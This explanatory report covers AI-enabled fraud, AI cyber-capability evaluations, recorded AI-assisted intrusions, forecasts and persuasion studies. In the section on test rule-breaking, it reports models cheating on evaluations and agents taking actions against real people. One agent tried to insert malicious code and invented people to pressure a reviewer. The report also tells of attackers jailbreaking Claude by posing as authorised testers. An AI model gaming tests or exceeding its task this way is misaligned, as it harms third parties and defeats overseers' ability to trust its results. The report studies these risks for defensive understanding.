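These causes are hard to separate because they mostly occur in the same cases. Cryptocurrency was involved in 74% or 83% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI, depending on which FBI table is used. A scam compound that takes payment in cryptocurrency and gives its workers ChatGPT will appear in the counts for both cryptocurrency and AI.

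Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and gives several reasons that have little to do with AI. Criminals place adverts for fake investments on the largest online platforms and open accounts at online banks that sign up customers quickly. They also use SIM boxes, devices that hold hundreds of SIM cards and let a gang abroad appear to be calling or texting from a local number. In October 2025, police arrested a Latvian group whose 1,200 SIM boxes held 40,000 cards. The group's customers had used them to create more than 49 million online accounts.

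The fraud boom began without AI, and other causes probably account for most of the money lost so far. But AI may make those causes worse. A gang with a bank of 40,000 SIM cards can contact far more people than its workers can talk to. When a chatbot drafts the answers to those who reply, the same number of workers can handle more victims.

Europol expects the threat to reach "unprecedented levels" as criminals use AI agents to automate parts of a fraud, though the same assessment describes criminal use of agents as still developing. Gressel and colleagues also expect more automation, partly because AI is getting cheaper and partly because police are raiding the compounds. If they are right, closing the compounds could free many trafficked people without reducing fraud much. The clearest sign of a shift to automation would be losses that kept rising as the compounds emptied.

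## How well AI systems can break into computers in tests

Cybercriminals also attack computers directly. An intruder first needs a way in, such as a stolen password or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets outsiders do things they shouldn't be able to. Once inside, the intruder explores the network, gains wider permissions and moves to other machines until they reach something valuable. Then they steal data, lock files or sabotage equipment. Defenders who notice in time can shut the intruder out, so an attack on a well-guarded organisation also has to go undetected.

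In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long cyberattacks without human help. Longer attacks are harder because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent has one try at each step and succeeds 90% of the time, it completes a 32-step attack in about 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes more than half. Small gains in reliability can therefore make long attacks feasible quite suddenly. About two months after the finding was published, a model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack.

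### Puzzles with a hidden flag

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has 96 narrow tasks roughly like this. The easiest are within reach of someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. The score is the share of attempts that succeed.

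Scores on hacking tests have risen fast. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models were completing apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

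A high score shows that a model has specialised skills that few people have. But each puzzle tests those skills in isolation, on a system known to contain a weakness. A criminal has to find a vulnerable system among many and plan what to do after getting in.

AISI also uses its narrow tasks to estimate how long a job a model can do alone. It assigns each task the time that a human expert would need, and then works out the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This length is the model's "time horizon". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, it was 16 minutes. If the horizon of the best models doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

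2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that autonomous AI cyber capability was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. For software engineering in general, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But these groups all use much the same method, so any errors in it could affect all their estimates.

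The direction of the trend is much better established than its exact speed. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Just six tasks take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so nobody can tell from them how much longer a task it could have managed. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) so that it can compare old and new models. The limit holds back recent models most, because they make better use of additional tokens. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

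### Flaws that nobody knew about

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) between finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. An attacker needs to do both. Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, but the evidence about finding flaws is more mixed.

Exploit writing is easier to test because testers can start from known flaws. In the benchmark ExploitBench, a model receives descriptions of 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. It earns points for each of 16 levels of control it gains, up to running any code inside the browser. In a joint evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI in July 2026, the strongest models reached the top level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws (CAISI, 2026).

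Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. A model that does well on such an index can turn a known flaw into a working attack, but it may not be able to find flaws on its own.

The best models had nearly mastered every benchmark Epoch AI could identify for finding flaws in source code, so it counted the serious flaws publicly recorded in the software of 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview. In May 2026 the count was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones if someone had spent as much on running them.

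The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one more flaw, which was minor, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model didn't discover any new classes of flaw.

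Somebody also has to check the flaws that a model flags. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of the flaws that frontier models flagged in the security company Palo Alto Networks' products were false alarms, though the rate fell once the models had more information about the systems they were searching. Skill at writing exploits helps with this checking, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Finding flaws and writing exploits are therefore less separate in practice than on benchmarks.

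Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of AISI's own research platform. AISI says they found several, including a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The system and its defences were real, but the models worked with the people who ran it, and a criminal would not have had that help.

Searches like these have since become routine. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

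### Attacks on a whole simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers can safely watch an attack. Tests on cyber ranges come closest to measuring what Bengio and colleagues said AI systems couldn't reliably do. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", an agent starts with access to one part of a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the testers record how many steps it completes.

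| Model | Weights | Average steps, out of 32 | Full completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models tested by July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range six times, up from three. Some of that improvement could be luck, because a model that succeeds half the time on average will still manage three or fewer completions in ten attempts about one time in six. But the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

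These results show that a model can plan and sustain a long attack on a small, weakly defended network once it has a foothold. AISI points out that no defenders were watching either range and that models were not penalised for setting off alarms. This matters because an agent that fails at a step can usually try again, and in Lohn's model of layered defences, described earlier, repeated tries are what give attackers away. On these ranges, retrying only used more tokens, so a model that noisily attacked every machine could score as well as one that went unnoticed. The builders had also deliberately included a route through the ranges.

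AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, finding routes the designers hadn't intended. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, failed every time.

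The February finding is therefore out of date for the best models, at least on simulated networks. Zero Energy also partly addresses the objection that the earlier ranges were too easy. But it is still a simulation, and staff at a real company may investigate an alert and change the defences during an attack. AISI also tested these models with their cyber safeguards turned off, so OpenAI's ordinary customers get less capable help than AISI did. Even so, the NCSC thought the result serious enough to publish a response the same week, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to organisations of every kind.

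### When models break the rules of the test

Models sometimes get the flag by cheating, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined for this behaviour sometimes tried to cheat without being told to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

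If testers miss the cheating, a score overstates what the model can do. AISI's staff read the records of each run before publishing, and as far as they know, no published result depends on a successful cheat. Detecting cheating gets harder as models improve, and asking a model whether it cheated doesn't reliably work. However, a model that cheats by breaking into the scoring system has shown some ability to hack, though not the ability that the testers set out to measure.

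According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 agents went beyond the test and took actions against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs of a range challenge. The runs used several models, which AISI had deliberately left connected to the internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

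The agent was trying to complete its task, and in some runs an error in the instructions had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. Ten runs under such unusual conditions can't show how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. The agent combined hacking with social engineering, which the puzzles and ranges don't score. A suspicious person stopped the attack, and simulated networks leave out that kind of defence. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October, it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

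### How soon anyone can download the same ability

The highest scores come from closed models tested with their safeguards off, and criminals can't normally get these versions. The best open-weight model may therefore matter more for crime than the best model overall, because anyone can download it and remove its refusals.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two groups use different tests, so the higher figure in October doesn't mean that the gap widened. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the gap had stayed about the same. The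 Chinese company Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones, the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which was released in June.

The lag varies with the skill. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, was about four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks but almost seven months behind on "The Last Ones". Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July, solved that range once, but CAISI found that it did not reach the top level on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws. CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, may understate the gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on it, but Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached the benchmark's practical ceiling, in which case small differences in score mean little.

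If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of six to seven months means that the best open models can handle tasks about 40% as long as the best closed models can. But open models are cheaper. A full attempt at a range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and AISI estimates $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users, so it didn't need to discover the flaws itself.

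Criminals may not need the best models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC links the recent growth in AI-assisted attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models", and that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. An organisation that hasn't fixed an old flaw is therefore exposed to attackers using models well behind the frontier.

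Organisations with better security have a little more time. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. By late September 2026, AISI already had GPT-6 Astra, which can solve Zero Energy. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar ability should be available to download in the first half of 2027.

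## AI-assisted intrusions on record and the balance between attack and defence

AI's role in a real intrusion is usually a matter of judgement, and how far we should trust that judgement depends on what evidence the person making it could see. Investigators have only the traces left on the victim's computers, where a command from an AI agent can look much like one from a person. The company that runs the model can see more, but only if the intruder used its servers. In a test, by contrast, the testers know which model is at work and record everything it does.

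### The cases so far

The first well-described cases date from 2025. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the security company Acronis, looking back on that year, named a data thief who used AI to scout targets and extract files, and a gang that allegedly used AI to negotiate ransoms with several victims.

In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier. It was confident that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security company doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a handful of important decisions. The group broke into a few of its targets. Claude sometimes reported passwords that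 didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic could read the group's requests to Claude, so it was a good judge of how much the model did. It could see less of the victims' networks, and it named no victims and put no figure on the damage. Some security researchers complained that it also withheld the technical details others would need to check its account. *The Threat Landscape*, an overview by the security company Darktrace, still refers to "alleged cases" of large-scale espionage with minimal human involvement. Even if Anthropic's estimate of the model's share of the work is right, the bottleneck formula implies that the people's share would limit the speed-up to between five and ten times.

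AI tools for breaking into computers became much easier to get in July 2026, when a free framework appeared that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws. According to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026), the FBI was warning by November that criminals and states were using the framework to breach government agencies and dozens of critical sectors. Some intruders had gained privileged access in under three hours after first targeting an organisation.

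One apparent victim was the European Commission. It detected an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it internally four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The public learned of it in November, when POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had found that the attackers had used the framework. The Commission then confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, but wouldn't name it.

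The attack reportedly disrupted staff systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. The defenders caused at least some of this disruption by taking several services offline as a precaution. On 19 November the Commission knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff as a whole. Five days later, Kovacs reported in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (2026) that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, an online training platform, and that the Commission had suspended access to the site.

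The Commission hasn't said who the attackers were or how much they did by hand. Intruders had breached its systems in January and March, months before the framework came out. The case is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted attackers can disrupt a large institution, but only weak evidence that they needed AI to do it.

Investigators have described in more detail how a person and an AI divided the work in an attack on schools by the ransomware gang 3AM. Baciu, who works for the security company Bitdefender, calls it in *3AM Hits European Schools* the first hybrid of human and AI work that the company had investigated. The investigators inferred that an AI was involved from the attacker's behaviour, as Woollacott explains in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (2026). A program seemed to feed the result of each command back to a model and run whatever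 the model returned. One clue was a request to the backup software with a login method that didn't match the manufacturer's manual, a typical mistake for a model writing from memory. A person apparently chose the objectives, while the agent did the repetitive work and retried whatever had failed.

India's national cyber emergency team, CERT-In, linked AI-assisted attacks to unauthorised payments at banks, other financial firms and companies that handle government-linked payments. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers altered business records or approvals so that the victims' own systems sent the money. Another Indian agency described the transactions as "multi-crore" (a crore is 10 million rupees, or roughly $100,000), but CERT-In gave no total. CERT-In estimated that in one campaign AI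 agents had cut the time between breaking in and doing the damage from days to a few hours.

Governments have blamed AI for other attacks but have given less explanation. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) mentions two. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and Canada's government said that AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure.

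In the AI-assisted intrusions where investigators have described who did what, people chose the aims and AI did much of the work of pursuing them, so these cases do not show AI hacking organisations by itself.

### The surge of late 2026

The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Martin reports that, in the agency's view, the tools didn't offer abilities that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. They did let attackers work faster, search more exhaustively, learn at once from failures and run many attacks cheaply. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. It thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

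A Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms gives some idea of the size of the rise (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026). These are some of the firms' figures for October 2026.

| Firm | Change in attacks or incidents | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sygnia | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than doubled | Average for 2026 |
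| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

Many of the firms gave increases of between 30% and 100%, and Kobie's article opens with the top of that range, saying that breaches "have doubled since last year". Some of the more dramatic figures don't measure breaches. A threefold rise at the cloud security company Wiz was in requests to investigate suspected breaches, and a fivefold rise at GuidePoint Security was in calls from regular customers. After a month of alarming news, people will probably call about things they would once have ignored. A victim turned away by one firm will also call another, which then counts the same attack again. On 29 October alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June.

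Publicity can't easily explain why so many firms recorded more actual incidents, so the rise is probably real. It is less clear whether the attacks became more damaging. At Rapid7, minor intrusions rose sharply while the number of severe ones stayed level, and a vice president there was wary of the idea that AI was overwhelming defenders. Sophos had no more incidents than a year before but billed 23% more hours, so the average incident took longer to handle.

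The survey also doesn't measure how much of the rise came from AI. The timing is consistent with AI playing a part, since the free framework appeared in July and the NCSC's rise began in September. But other things were making crime easier too. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, thinks "white label" services, which let a gang rent the infrastructure it needs for extortion, have likely contributed to the growth in new ransomware groups. An earlier count by the security company CrowdStrike found that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, 2026), but such a count can also rise because investigators have learned to recognise AI or have started looking for it.

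Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, the largest reported loss of the month and more than a quarter of all losses Americans reported to the FBI for 2025. Claims Journal describes the theft alongside breaches that people attribute to AI but doesn't say who found that AI played any part in it, so we shouldn't yet count it as AI-related harm.

Criminals also seem to have run into a bottleneck. Sygnia's chief executive said that when one American firm agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. This is a single anecdote, and his company sells help against such gangs, but it is what we would expect if AI sped up the break-ins and people still had to collect the money.

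### Where the 84% figure comes from

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* publicised a survey by Semperis, a company that sells protection for login and identity systems. The 84% figure is based on victims' own reports, since the survey covered 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*).

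Ransomware victims often can't tell whether the attackers used AI. A school's IT manager, for example, may assume that AI was responsible because an attack moved quickly. Even Bitdefender's specialists had to infer AI's role in the 3AM attack from small oddities in the commands.

"Linked" is also a loose word. The summary of Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". It also says that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and that 44% said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI agents or systems. These two figures add up to 84, though Semperis doesn't say that it calculated the headline figure this way. If it did, the AI belonged to the victim in more than half of the cases that make up the 84%. A criminal who used a stolen password to question a company's chatbot would count, even if he did everything else by hand.

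The sources also differ on what the 84% is a share of. CBS News describes it as a share of victims, but Semperis describes it as a share of attacks. These could be very different numbers, since 69% of respondents reported more than one attack within a year. If every victim were attacked three times, once with AI, then AI would have been used against 100% of victims but in only a third of attacks.

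A survey from three months earlier used a different question about AI and got a different result. According to Palmer's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026), about two thirds of victims thought AI had made the attack on them more effective. Both surveys are reasonable evidence that many victims believe AI was involved, but neither shows how often it was.

An earlier figure of this kind was completely discredited. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed about 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. It was a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, written by two MIT-affiliated researchers and two employees of the company Safe Security. The trade press accepted the figure uncritically. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) reported that it came from 2,800 incidents in 2023 and 2024 and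 that attackers were deploying AI agents able to carry out whole campaigns by themselves. That should have raised suspicion, because in 2023 the best models managed only apprentice-level hacking tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others publicly criticised the paper. Techzine reports that specialists couldn't work out how the researchers had decided that AI was involved, and that the paper cited malware projects that had been inactive for years. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in November 2025, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* describes, and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

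Beaumont argued that "generative AI ransomware is not a thing". The blog post *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his reasoning that incident responders kept finding that attackers got in by the same old methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. The 3AM case suggests that his denial was out of date a year later. But his observation about these methods has held up well, and it is compatible with heavy use of AI, because an agent can try a stolen password as easily as a person can.

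### How the NCSC's forecasts have held up

We can compare these events with the NCSC's published forecasts. The NCSC uses a standard British scale on which "unlikely" means a chance of about 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50% and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%.

The NCSC's first forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and looked two years ahead. The agency was almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving existing methods. It expected unskilled criminals to gain the most, above all in social engineering, which fits the later evidence on fraud. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with moving around inside a network after breaking in, and to give novices none.

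The second part of the forecast was too cautious. The espionage campaign happened within the two years, and Anthropic reported that Claude had done much of the work inside the victims' networks as well. The NCSC had expected advanced uses to require good training data and expertise in AI, yet the group used a commercial model. But the agency had assumed no major breakthrough, and had called it a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread.

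In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to stay involved. No documented attack on a real organisation clearly contradicts this. But less than a year after the forecast, models were completing whole attacks on simulated networks, so the forecast has little margin left. The NCSC also warned that surprises were likely, and "unlikely" still leaves a one-in-three chance.

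Other parts of that forecast have been more accurate. The agency expected more attacks through known methods rather than new ones, which is close to what it described in November 2026. It also thought it almost certain that there would be a "digital divide" between organisations that kept up with AI and a large number that didn't. By June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, was warning that AI would transform attack and defence within months. The NCSC dates the start of its marked rise to about three months later.

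In its newest forecast, the annual review of November 2026, the NCSC says it is highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, as Constantin reports in *NCSC annual review* (2026). The agency also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends by then.

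An attack much less severe than a blackout would fulfil the ransomware forecast. In Britain, critical infrastructure includes health care and finance as well as power and water, and ransomware gangs already attack hospitals, so a gang would only have to add AI to its malware. It may also be hard to tell whether the forecast has come true. In the 3AM attack, an AI agent worked almost entirely through legitimate tools built into Windows, and the main piece of malware was the program that encrypted files. After a similar attack on a water company, experts could disagree about whether the malware was AI-powered.

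States have reasons to attack infrastructure with or without AI. Britain and the EU blame Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. The NCSC says the attack could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had worked.

### Whether AI favours attackers

A software flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it. Developers have some advantages over attackers because they have the source code, can search it before release, and can protect everyone who uses the program with one fix. If AI finds most of the serious flaws in widely used software and developers remove them, attackers will have fewer flaws to exploit, however good their models are.

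A published fix also helps attackers. They can compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw, then write an exploit to use against anyone who hasn't updated. AI makes this quick and easy, and CERT-In reports that attackers in India are already doing it. In May 2025, the NCSC estimated that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and said AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

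Suppose attackers used to need five days to write an exploit and now need a few hours. A company that installs fixes after six days used to be at risk for one day and is now at risk for almost six. A company that takes 60 days goes from 55 days of risk to nearly 60. Faster exploits therefore increase exposure most, in proportion, for organisations that were fairly prompt. The slow ones were already exposed most of the time. They often stayed safe because nobody had got round to attacking them, and cheap agents that search exhaustively remove that protection.

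A wave of newly discovered flaws makes this worse, because someone has to test and install each fix. Suppose a hospital's IT department can handle 40 fixes a month and the number it receives rises from 30 to 60. It then falls behind by 20 a month, and after half a year it has three months of work waiting. It can reduce the danger by starting with systems outsiders can reach and letting routine updates install automatically. But some hospital equipment has to be shut down for updates, and a bad update can do as much damage as an intruder.

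On 21 October 2026, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The researchers were on the defenders' side, but their findings still caused some disruption.

Defenders can also use AI to watch their networks and respond to attacks. In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC expected this to offset some of the threat. But Martin reports that David Chismon, the agency's technology chief for architecture, now expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

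One reason is that mistakes harm defenders more than attackers. An attacking agent that tries the wrong password can usually try another, but a defending agent that wrongly shuts down a payroll system disrupts the organisation it is protecting. Organisations therefore want a person to approve such decisions, which takes time.

Detecting noisy attackers helps only if somebody responds before the damage is done. If an intruder can gain privileged access in under three hours, a company that reads its alerts each morning may not learn of an overnight attack until it is over. Attackers can also become quieter once inside. In the Indian cases, the fraudulent payments went through normal approval procedures without raising an alert.

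*The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes defenders already struggling with false alarms and newly found flaws as well as attacks.

Still, most defences that work against human intruders also work against AI-assisted ones. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's review began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Victims also seem to be refusing to pay more often. In Semperis's surveys, the share that paid a ransom fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 victims, found that the median payment also fell, although the average cost of recovery rose.

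Sophos found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees were falling further behind larger ones at stopping attacks before the criminals encrypted their data. So AI may favour defenders at a bank that can fix flaws within hours but attackers at a school with one IT technician, even when both organisations face the same tools.

Part of the surge may be temporary. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, attributes the growing threat to weaknesses that organisations had long tolerated and that attackers can now find at scale. If attackers are working through a backlog of old weaknesses, attacks should become less profitable as organisations fix them. But organisations don't always fix their weaknesses after an attack. Pogorelec points out that some businesses, under pressure to reopen, restore their systems before they know whether the intruders have gone.

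## What experiments show about how AI changes minds

Researchers can measure how much AI persuades people by having a model argue with some people and not with others. They have now done this with tens of thousands of people, mostly on political questions. This evidence is more direct than the evidence on cyberattacks, where investigators have to work out afterwards how much AI contributed.

### How a persuasion experiment works

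A typical participant first rates her agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then puts her at random into one of two groups. In the treatment group, she has a text conversation with a model that tries to win her over to the statement. In the control group, she chats about something unrelated to politics, or doesn't chat at all. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate

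effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

Ratings can change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, someone may reconsider her opinion after explaining it in writing. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so changes like this occur in both and cancel out when researchers compare the groups. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and lets researchers see whether opponents moved more than supporters.

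An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with adults in the UK. Across three experiments, 42,357 people took part. The published figure of 76,977 counts repeat participants more than once. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges with the model, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

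Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved it by almost three points more.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

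They also trained models specifically to persuade. They found that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, though the average gains were smaller. Their more successful method used past conversations to predict which replies would work. It added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open-weight models achieved without it, but only 0.6 points to the 9.8 for commercial models, which had already had extensive post-training. The method made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Propagandists may therefore not need a frontier model, in which case refusals built into the big companies' models wouldn't stop them.

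The instructions given to the models also mattered. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, or 27% more. Appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their views at length before arguing, a technique human canvassers use, both worked less well than having no particular strategy. These techniques may still work better when people use them than when a chatbot does.

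The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this. Across the different instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

### Why the most persuasive models were less accurate

About 81% of the claims in these conversations were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of human professionals. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 also made more false claims than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

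Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at the combinations of model, training and instructions that should persuade best. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made more than 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate and about as persuasive as before. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). If he is right, better models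 could become more accurate without becoming less persuasive, though they could still mislead people with a one-sided selection of true facts.

### Voters, campaign adverts and expert persuaders

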